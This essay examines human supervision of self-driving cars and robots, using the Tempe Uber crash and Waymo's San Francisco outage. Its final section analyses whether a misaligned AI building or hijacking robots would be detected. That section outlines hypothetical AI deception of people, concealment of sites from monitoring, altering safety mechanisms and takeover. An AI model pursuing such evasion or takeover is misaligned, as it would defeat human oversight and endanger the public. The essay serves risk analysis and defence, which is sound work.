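The fan-out formula assumes that a robot calls when it needs help. A person on the loop may also have to notice a problem that the robot hasn't detected, which is much harder.

In the classic experiment on vigilance, the psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps for two hours. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key when it did. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

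People can miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is consistent. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it stayed constant. They seem to have learned to trust the steady system and turned their attention to their other tasks.

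Automation bias can similarly make people worse at a task when a computer advises them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) put 80 students through a simulated flying task and gave some of them an automated aid that pointed out important events. When the aid missed an event that the instruments showed to everyone, the students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

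These were laboratory tasks lasting hours at most, and failures were far more frequent than in a modern self-driving car. Waymo's test cars in California averaged about 31,000 km between takeovers in 2025. At 50 km/h, that is one takeover every 620 hours, or about 15 working weeks. Nobody can run a laboratory experiment with gaps that long, but there is little reason to expect people to be more alert in the fifteenth week than in the second hour.

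### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. A trained operator was in the driving seat to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

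| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detect the woman |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver would have the woman in view |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises that a collision is imminent but holds off braking |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The software sounds an alert |
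| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

The software failed first. It classified the woman first as a vehicle, then as a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It also wasn't designed to handle people crossing outside a marked crossing. By the time it detected the danger, the car could have avoided the crash only by braking harder than Uber's design allowed. The software then waited one second, partly to give the operator a chance to take over. When it sounded the alert, the car was about 4 m from the woman.

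The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other.

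The crash closely fits the research on reliable automation. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB found no sign that she was tired or poorly trained, and she had received a performance reward a few months before. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation.

She was able to respond to a clear request from the car at least once. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that it was handing back control, and she took over three seconds later. But avoiding the crash required her to notice a danger that the car had not reported, while a video was distracting her.

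By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's criteria, the car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to an obvious human reason, avoiding a person in the road. Whether the tracing condition was met is less clear. It requires a person who understood the car's limits beforehand and accepted responsibility for them, so it is not enough that investigators could easily identify people who had made mistakes. It is doubtful that anyone met this standard, because Uber left the emergency to the operator without checking whether she was watching.

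### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed the replies.

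The Voice of San Francisco reported that the cars first drove through the dark junctions without difficulty, but that their requests had overloaded remote staff by evening. Cars waiting for an answer stood at junctions and in traffic lanes. The robotaxis stalled more than 1,500 times (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). News reports often give this figure as the number of stalled cars, but one car could account for several stops.

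The stops disrupted emergency services. A dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

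In this case too many cars needed the supervisors at the same time; the supervisors had not stopped paying attention. The queue in the earlier table was calculated as if robots call independently, but a power cut makes a whole district of cars call for the same reason. If 200 cars call at once and 20 people are free to answer, each taking a minute per car, the last 20 cars wait nine minutes. Everyone is already working without a pause, and adding a few staff would barely shorten the wait.

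The confirmation rule was cautious. Waymo says it introduced these checks early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts. Although each request made sense for the car that sent it, the requests together defeated the caution's wider purpose of keeping people safe on the streets.

Remote staff were also limited in what they could command a car to do. San Francisco's fire department said remote staff sometimes could not move a stalled car even after firefighters reached them by phone. The American team that can move a stopped car remotely can do so at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h), and Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that the team had never moved one outside training, according to The Star.

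Controlling the fleet as a whole worked better, though it was slow. After city officials asked residents to stay off the roads, Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. This took one decision for the fleet instead of hundreds for individual cars.

### What staffing ratios show

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the company's fleet at 3,000 vehicles. With roughly 70 remote agents, that is about one agent for every 43 vehicles. At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio for cars on the road. Other companies have published even less.

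These agents answer requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice. If every car were on the road and each request took a minute, the fan-out formula implies that a car would have to go at least 42 minutes between requests, on average. In practice the gap would need to be longer, to leave some slack. Agents who share one queue have an advantage over agents with 43 cars each, because a free agent can take a call from any car.

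Human Progress, a website that promotes optimism about technology, argues that the ratio of one person to 43 cars proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is a fair inference about an ordinary day. The site also reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. The Chinese figure is second-hand, and the two ratios may describe different jobs. Someone who must watch three cars could be as busy as someone who waits for calls from 43.

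The ratio of supervisors to machines is a poor measure of control. Uber's self-driving test car had its own operator in the driver's seat when it struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018.

### What a communication delay costs

A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and the car receives each command slightly late. For a car travelling at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a*, the distance needed to stop is

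*v* × (video delay + reaction time + command delay) + *v*²/2*a*.

The table uses the Tempe car's speed of 44 mph (19.7 m/s) and its braking deceleration of 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity. It allows one second for the driver to react and assumes the same delay in both directions.

| Delay each way | Distance added by the delay | Distance while the driver reacts | Braking distance | Total |
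|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (driver in the car) | 0 m | 19.7 m | 21.4 m | 41.1 m |
| 150 milliseconds | 5.9 m | 19.7 m | 21.4 m | 47.0 m |
| 250 milliseconds | 9.8 m | 19.7 m | 21.4 m | 50.9 m |
| 500 milliseconds | 19.7 m | 19.7 m | 21.4 m | 60.8 m |

The middle rows match the typical delays Waymo reports for its American centres (150 milliseconds) and overseas ones (250 milliseconds). May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gave 500 milliseconds as its worst case, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

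Waymo and May Mobility don't allow their remote staff to drive in traffic. The table shows why they might avoid it, but doesn't describe how their cars stop today. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a delay of 250 milliseconds each way adds only about 2.2 m to the stopping distance. For a pavement robot moving at 1 m/s, it adds half a metre.

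Fractions of a second matter much less when a car is stationary and waiting for advice. The long waits in San Francisco came from the queue, not the network. But advice can still be wrong or out of date, and the car's software doesn't always catch the error. All seven companies in the Markey investigation said their software would ignore dangerous suggestions, yet the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The senator's report raises the possibility that a slow connection contributed, but doesn't establish that it did.

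### Is constant supervision worth keeping?

The argument against constant supervision is that people are bad at it. In Tempe, the car's standard emergency braking would probably have done more than the human supervisor did. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with that braking switched on and a driver who did nothing. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, reached a similar conclusion on a closed track.

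Waymo's record seems to support the same view. The company doesn't watch its cars continuously, yet it claims 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco, according to KQED. The figure is Waymo's own, and it compares the cars with human drivers, so it can't show whether the same cars would be safer if somebody watched them.

The best reason for keeping a watcher is that some machines in trouble, like the Waymos that drove into construction zones, never send a request for help. A watcher might notice the mistake, particularly if it develops slowly. The supervisor of a pavement robot that takes a wrong turn at 1 m/s has tens of seconds to react, whereas the operator of the Tempe car had at most four.

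Supervisors can still prevent errors after the software improves, but each prevented error costs more. Suppose a fleet makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its supervisors catch 90, so ten get through. Engineers then cut the errors to ten, and the bored supervisors catch only half. Five errors now get through, even though the supervisors have become much worse at catching them. Without supervisors, all ten would get through. But the company now pays the same staff to prevent five errors instead of 90, so each prevented error costs 18 times as much. At some point the money would probably do more good if spent on better brakes or sensors.

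For fast vehicles, that point may come early because a remote person can rarely act in time. It should come later for slow machines, for new designs whose faults nobody has yet discovered, and for decisions about a whole fleet. The evidence is weaker than it should be because the companies with the most relevant data don't publish how often their supervisors prevent harm.

### Which remedies would help?

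Tempe and San Francisco needed almost opposite remedies.

| Remedy | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Would probably have prevented the crash or a severe impact | No help, because the cars had already stopped |
| A camera that warns an inattentive supervisor | Might have helped | No help, because attention was not the problem |
| More people | A second person in the car might have noticed | Would have shortened the queue if they could start quickly |
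| Software that asks for fewer confirmations | No help, because the car never asked | Would have shortened the queue |
| Taking the fleet off the road early | No help | Would have kept many cars out of the way |

Automatic safe stops can protect a vehicle when nobody answers its request. Aurora's driverless lorries would pull off the motorway or make a similar manoeuvre, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). This works well for one vehicle with somewhere to go, but in San Francisco the harm came from many cars stopping in the road at once.

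Alerts are useful only if they come early enough. Volvo's collision warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before the Tempe crash. The operator had taken three seconds to respond to the earlier warning, so she might still have reacted too late. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that alerts operators when they look away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. This addresses inattention before an emergency begins. Uber also went back to two operators and limited each person to four hours per shift in the driving seat.

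Companies disagree about how long remote staff can stay alert. May Mobility's letter to the senator describes a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, with phones out of reach and no web browsing at the workstation. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Mackworth's watchers got worse within half an hour, which favours shorter spells. But they were staring at a clock, which is a different task from answering occasional calls.

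Waymo's main response to the power cut was to reduce the need for human help. It gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue for human help, but the software now makes decisions that people used to check, so fewer people will be able to notice if it is wrong about a junction. Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but it didn't tell the hearing how many people it had added.

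A legal limit on the number of machines per person would be easy to inspect, but it would treat a robot that calls for help every ten minutes like one that calls once a day. A limit on waiting time would be closer to what matters, provided that it also applied when many machines call at once. Suppose a company has 20 people on duty who each take a minute per call, and no car may wait more than two minutes. The company can run only 60 cars if all of them might call at once, but 600 if no more than a tenth would ever call together. To know which assumption was realistic, a regulator would need the records of requests and waiting times that companies now keep to themselves.

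## Would robots run by a misaligned AI be noticed?

The supervisors in Tempe and San Francisco dealt with cars that went wrong by accident. A **misaligned AI** pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and some researchers fear that a very capable one might use robots to become independent of people or overpower them. No AI has done this, so accounts of how it would happen are hypothetical, and the evidence comes from related cases, mainly data centres and ordinary robot fleets.

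### The visibility argument

AI systems run on computers, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. To survive without people, an AI would need robots to run power stations, repair cables and eventually make chips. According to the visibility argument, people would see this infrastructure being built and attack it before it was finished.

The argument that ordinary robots and factories would be too conspicuous was first used to explain why some takeover scenarios rely on nanotechnology, in the form of self-replicating machines too small to see. Since nobody has built such nanotechnology, the argument can also sound reassuring. It has four premises.

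1. The AI needs machines in the physical world.
2. Those machines, and the sites that build and power them, leave traces.
3. People interpret the traces correctly.
4. People respond in time.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

Slow construction gives people more chances to notice. One scenario allows about a year for robots to build more robots, with chip factories as the main difficulty. If investigators have a 5% chance each month of recognising a site for what it is, they have a 46% chance of doing so within one year and 71% within two. These figures assume that the monthly chances are independent, which is unlikely, because an inspector who has accepted an innocent explanation in March will probably accept it again in April.

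### Does an AI need robots?

Sceptics of takeover scenarios argue that dependence on people and infrastructure severely limits an AI, however intelligent it is. It would start without control of any mines, factories or power stations, and few robots can mend a power line or replace a failed server. New technology also requires experiments, specialised equipment and practical experience, which thinking faster can't fully replace. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production. Some of these sceptics conclude that keeping people in charge of weapons and essential infrastructure is a better safeguard than trying to ensure that every AI has good goals.

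Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that an AI could accomplish a lot without a body. For illustration, he assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computers used for training could then supply 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. These copies could earn money and pay, deceive or threaten people into doing physical work for them.

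Software already directs some human work, as in the many warehouses where people collect the items a computer assigns them. An AI that acted through such workers might have no robots for anyone to notice, but it would still depend on people, who could talk to the police or stop work. Several hundred million copies would also need enormous data centres. The first premise is therefore fairly strong for an AI whose goal is to survive without people, and much weaker for one that would exert power through them.

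It is also unclear how many robots a misaligned AI would need to manage without humans. Some people think a few could be enough after a catastrophe, because they could build more from parts salvaged from cars and electronics. If each robot built two working copies before wearing out, one robot would have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. Others reply that the first robots would soon break down and that each improvised generation would be less precise than the last. The population would shrink if robots built, on average, less than one working replacement each. Current robots struggle to get through a week without human help, which favours the second view. But because the catastrophe comes first in this scenario, there may be nobody left to notice the robots.

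### What a robot-run site would reveal

The robots themselves might not use much power. A thousand robots averaging 200 W each would use 200 kW. The computers at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, draw 946 MW, according to the research institute Epoch AI, which is over 4,700 times as much. A large robot-run operation would probably be easier to find through its computers, factories and power supply than through its robots.

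| Trace | Where it might appear | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellite and aerial photographs | A warehouse or ordinary factory |
| Power supply | Substations, gas turbines, grid records | Any heavy industry |
| Heat | Infrared images, rows of cooling fans | A conventional data centre |
| Exhaust gases | Satellites that measure pollution | A gas power station |
| Deliveries | Suppliers' records, lorry traffic | A growing business |
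| Permits | Planning and environmental offices | A lawful owner with ordinary plans |

Data centres are a useful test because researchers have studied how to find undeclared ones in case governments agree to limit AI development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends satellite images, infrared sensors and energy monitoring, and describes the heat from AI chips as difficult to mask. As a precedent, it cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which routinely uses satellite images to check what governments say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that companies supplying specialised data-centre parts could disclose their sales, since a hidden site needs many things besides chips.

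Satellite images can contradict a company's account of its progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed construction of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images were a better guide to progress than the announcement.

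The same study describes the original Colossus data centre in Memphis, run by the AI company xAI. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but in spring 2025 photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. People saw the turbines, understood their significance and got a response within months, but the site was already well known and someone had paid for a flight over it.

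A satellite can also detect exhaust gas that doesn't show up in photographs. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas power plant that supplies Colossus 2. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour. Each of its pixels covers about 9 km², so it can't make out individual turbines, but the researchers still found the plant's plume.

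1. *Align.* They rotated the hourly images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, which put the plumes on top of one another.
2. *Average.* They combined two weeks of images to reduce random noise.
3. *Subtract.* They removed the pollution that Memphis produced before the plant opened.
4. *Calculate.* They multiplied the amount of gas across the plume by the wind speed and converted the result into total nitrogen oxides.
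5. *Correct.* They tested the method on seven power plants whose emissions were already known. It gave figures that were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they scaled up the result for Colossus 2.

For the months after February 2026, the uncorrected estimate was 489 kg an hour. Multiplying by 1.78 gives 870 kg, plus or minus 165 kg. This is about 19 times the 47 kg expected from the plant's permit, which covers 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls. Construction of the permanent turbines had fallen behind, and the plant was relying on temporary ones. In late July, only 14 of its 69 turbines had pollution controls.

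This is impressive evidence that a large site leaves traces its owner hasn't announced, but much weaker evidence that a satellite could find an unknown site. The method required Gauld and colleagues to know where the plant was and when it had opened. They also say that emissions at the expected level would have been undetectable.

Ships are a closer parallel to a machine meant to avoid attention. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* explains that a ship can stop broadcasting its identity, but satellites can still locate its radar beams. The second premise is therefore strong for anything on an industrial scale, but weaker for a workshop with a few dozen robots, which might leave no more trace than any other small business.

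### From seeing a site to understanding it

Existing methods are better at watching known sites than at discovering new ones. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs well suited to tracking construction, but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres or monitoring what happens inside them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and may not even distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Cooling equipment can help identify a data centre, and so can infrared images, because a data centre that runs day and night may stay at a nearly constant temperature.

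Epoch AI has tried to find and measure large AI data centres using satellite images, permits and news reports. In November 2025 its database covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year later the database had 96 sites with a total power capacity of 19.6 GW, well above New York City's peak demand. Epoch acknowledges that it misses many smaller sites. Most of the missing computing power is missing because its owners have had no reason to publish the details, not because they are trying to hide it.

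Epoch AI's analysts estimate a site's power use by counting its cooling fans, though the true cooling capacity can be twice or half their estimate. They also look for signs that a building is in use. For a Meta data centre in Utah, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists blurred fans, which suggest movement, and cars parked by the entrances. A site staffed by robots would have fewer cars, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that it was idle. Alternatively, fans running at full speed beside an empty car park might make the analyst suspicious.

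Even a perfect description of the building wouldn't reveal who was using it, because AI companies rent computers from other firms and, as Epoch notes, sometimes keep the arrangement secret. No camera can show whether an AI inside is following its owner's instructions. Most of the unusual sites would turn out to have innocent explanations, like the drone alarms discussed earlier.

This problem is central to Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems could persuade or pay human allies to acquire property and servers. He argues that authorities would find it very hard to detect the danger and respond to it because the site would officially belong to people. This is an argument rather than evidence, but it fits the limits of registries, since a land record might correctly name the owner without showing who was making the decisions.

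Human ownership would also create witnesses. In most developed countries a large factory needs permits, and local officials will want to meet the person in charge and find out what the factory is for. Workers would see what they were building, and some might report it. Sceptics argue that moving to a remote island wouldn't help, because building ports and an airfield there would attract attention too. This argument is convincing for a weapons factory, but less so for a data centre or a factory making household robots, because the owner could answer every official's question truthfully without raising suspicion.

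### When people buy the robots openly

The visibility of robots would help expose a misaligned AI only if the AI had something to hide. If robots are useful, companies will buy them, governments will encourage them and people will be glad to have them at home, so nobody would treat the sight of them as a warning. A misaligned AI might only have to wait while people built the infrastructure for it.

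In one version of this scenario, the robot economy gradually outgrows the human one, and the companies that run it can then pay more for land, security and political influence. People who lose their homes or livelihoods might feel that a powerful landlord was pushing them out, and have few ways to organise against it. This would happen in full view, as the enclosure of common land did in early modern England, but there would be no obvious moment to attack because no enemy base would appear.

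Thousands of robotaxis and delivery robots already work in public, and people in the busiest places barely look at them. There is no sign that a misaligned AI is behind this. Alt and colleagues argue that companies redesign spaces around what machines do well, as they have in warehouses and ports. People then lose the practical knowledge needed to run or repair these places themselves, and the change is hard to reverse.

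This reply is the most damaging to the visibility argument because it holds even if the first two premises are true. However, open deployment has some advantages for people, who would know where most of the robots were and who had sold them, and could set conditions before allowing more. The robots would also have to behave well for years, during which researchers could test the AI that controls them. A better warning sign than the number of robots might be how long hospitals, ports and power companies could keep working with their robots switched off. An outside body could measure that in drills.

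### Robots already in circulation

An attacker could hijack existing robots instead of building its own, and outsiders would see only ordinary robots at work until the attack began. In a 2025 analysis for RAND, Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an enemy's control. They consider attacks by criminals, hostile governments and misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. In their worst scenarios, an attacker directs large numbers of hijacked vehicles, drones and other robots against infrastructure.

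These are scenarios, and the analysis doesn't estimate how likely they are. Barez reports that he and his colleagues manipulated AI-controlled robots into hazardous acts in tests, which is some evidence for the underlying weakness. But manipulating individual robots is still far from coordinating thousands of different models in the real world.

RAND's proposals include the following. The final column gives one difficulty with each.

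| Proposal | Purpose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Status beacon | Tells people, other robots and authorised control systems nearby where the robot is and what state it is in | A compromised robot's reports may be unreliable |
| Authorised human control | Gives approved people an encrypted link for steering the robot away from danger | Someone must be available to use the link and protect it |
| Safe shutdown | Makes a faulty robot avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then go somewhere safe | Some of the robot must still be working properly |
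| Limits on capability | Restricts speed, strength, range of motion or onboard computing to what the job requires | The robot becomes less useful for other jobs |
| Updates only at authorised wired charging stations | Prevents anyone from changing the software while the robot is working | Urgent repairs have to wait until the robot returns |

Vermeer and colleagues would also ban AGI from robots' control systems and weapons from civilian robots. For the remaining risks, they prefer limits that depend on the setting. A robot vacuum cleaner would be acceptable in most homes and offices but not in a military command centre. Unlike the beacon, limits on capability don't require anyone to notice the hijacking, because a vacuum cleaner can't do much damage whoever controls it.

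They have doubts about their own proposals. The abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it valuable, so governments and companies may not agree a ban is necessary. Malicious builders could ignore the rules, and law-abiding companies might follow the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose. There may also be too many robots to inspect. Suppose a country has a million robots, of which 1,000 break the rules. Inspectors who checked a random 1% would examine 10,000 robots and find about ten of the 1,000, leaving 990 in use. The sample would show roughly how common violations were, but would be a poor way to find a small group of dangerous machines.

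One proposal in the public debate would let repair robots work only under an on-site operator, who could control up to ten of them. A critic objected that an inspector can't easily tell whether a robot also has an internet connection. Human-level dexterity is much easier to observe, so a ban on highly dexterous robots would be simpler to check. But society would lose many of the benefits of robots, and countries that ignored the ban would gain an economic advantage.

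### Would people respond in time?

Detecting a problem doesn't guarantee a quick response. The satellite first detected emissions from the Colossus 2 power plant in December 2025, at about 530 kg an hour, and by August 2026 they had reached about 1,250 kg an hour. The plant was publicly known during those months and faced a lawsuit over its pollution, but its operator kept adding turbines. Governments would presumably act faster against a hostile AI than against a polluter, but they would first have to agree that they were facing a hostile AI.

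Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts that people could use them to prevent it. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. In his scenario, isolated incidents of AI systems causing trouble don't persuade the world to stop using AI. Some sceptics expect instead that a clear outside threat would unite people who normally disagree. Both positions rely on historical or psychological analogies and have little direct evidence.

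The visibility argument also depends on people being able to attack what they see. If an AI secretly controlled the government of a country with nuclear weapons, other countries might see its robot factories growing but hesitate to attack them. They might also be reluctant to give up their own AI systems for fear of falling behind.

Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet of robots already at work may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Suppose 100,000 robots are in separate homes, and 1,000 technicians can each reach 20 a day. Visiting them all would take five days, even if every owner were at home and every robot stayed where it was.

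A permanent network connection could reduce this to minutes. Waymo used one to clear its cars from San Francisco's streets during the power cut. But Alt and colleagues warn that keeping robots permanently connected creates security risks and serious privacy concerns, particularly in homes. The connection that lets a company stop every robot at once is also an attractive target for anyone who wants to control them. If the AI running the robots is misaligned, a stop command that depends on its cooperation is of little use.

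Barez therefore recommends safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. These would help most when someone is beside the robot. However, Alt and colleagues predict that more capable robots might be able to alter their own hardware, including its safety mechanisms, which most of today's robots can't do.

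People would have more time than these arguments imply, because robots depend on electricity. Most robots would run down within hours or days if people cut the power to their chargers. Cutting the power would do more harm the more hospitals, homes and transport systems relied on the same supply.

### A proposed role-play test

Much of this disagreement is about how conspicuous a rogue AI would be, and one proposal is to test this with a game. A team of experts would play the AI and try to survive, acquire resources and build a self-sustaining industry. They could use current AI systems and realistic robots, with volunteers standing in for unavailable machines. They could earn money and buy parts, but any hacking would be simulated and have the system owner's permission. The rules would ban speculative inventions such as nanobots. In an easy version, the team would start in an automated warehouse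 with solar panels and its own data centre. In a hard version, they would start in a basement with a computer, some tools and a few hobby robots.

The game could replace some guesses with observations, for example about how much power and how many deliveries such a project would need. But volunteers can climb stairs, open doors and recover with a night's sleep, so they would make the AI's task look too easy. Neighbours might also ignore a group of people carrying equipment, whereas they would stare at robots.

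A fair test would also need people trying to detect the project. They should have to pick it out from many ordinary workshops and warehouses, without knowing whether any site was part of the game. Otherwise the game would show how fast the project could grow, but not whether anyone would notice it. Even then, a game lasting a few weeks couldn't test the scenario in which people spend years buying the robots themselves.
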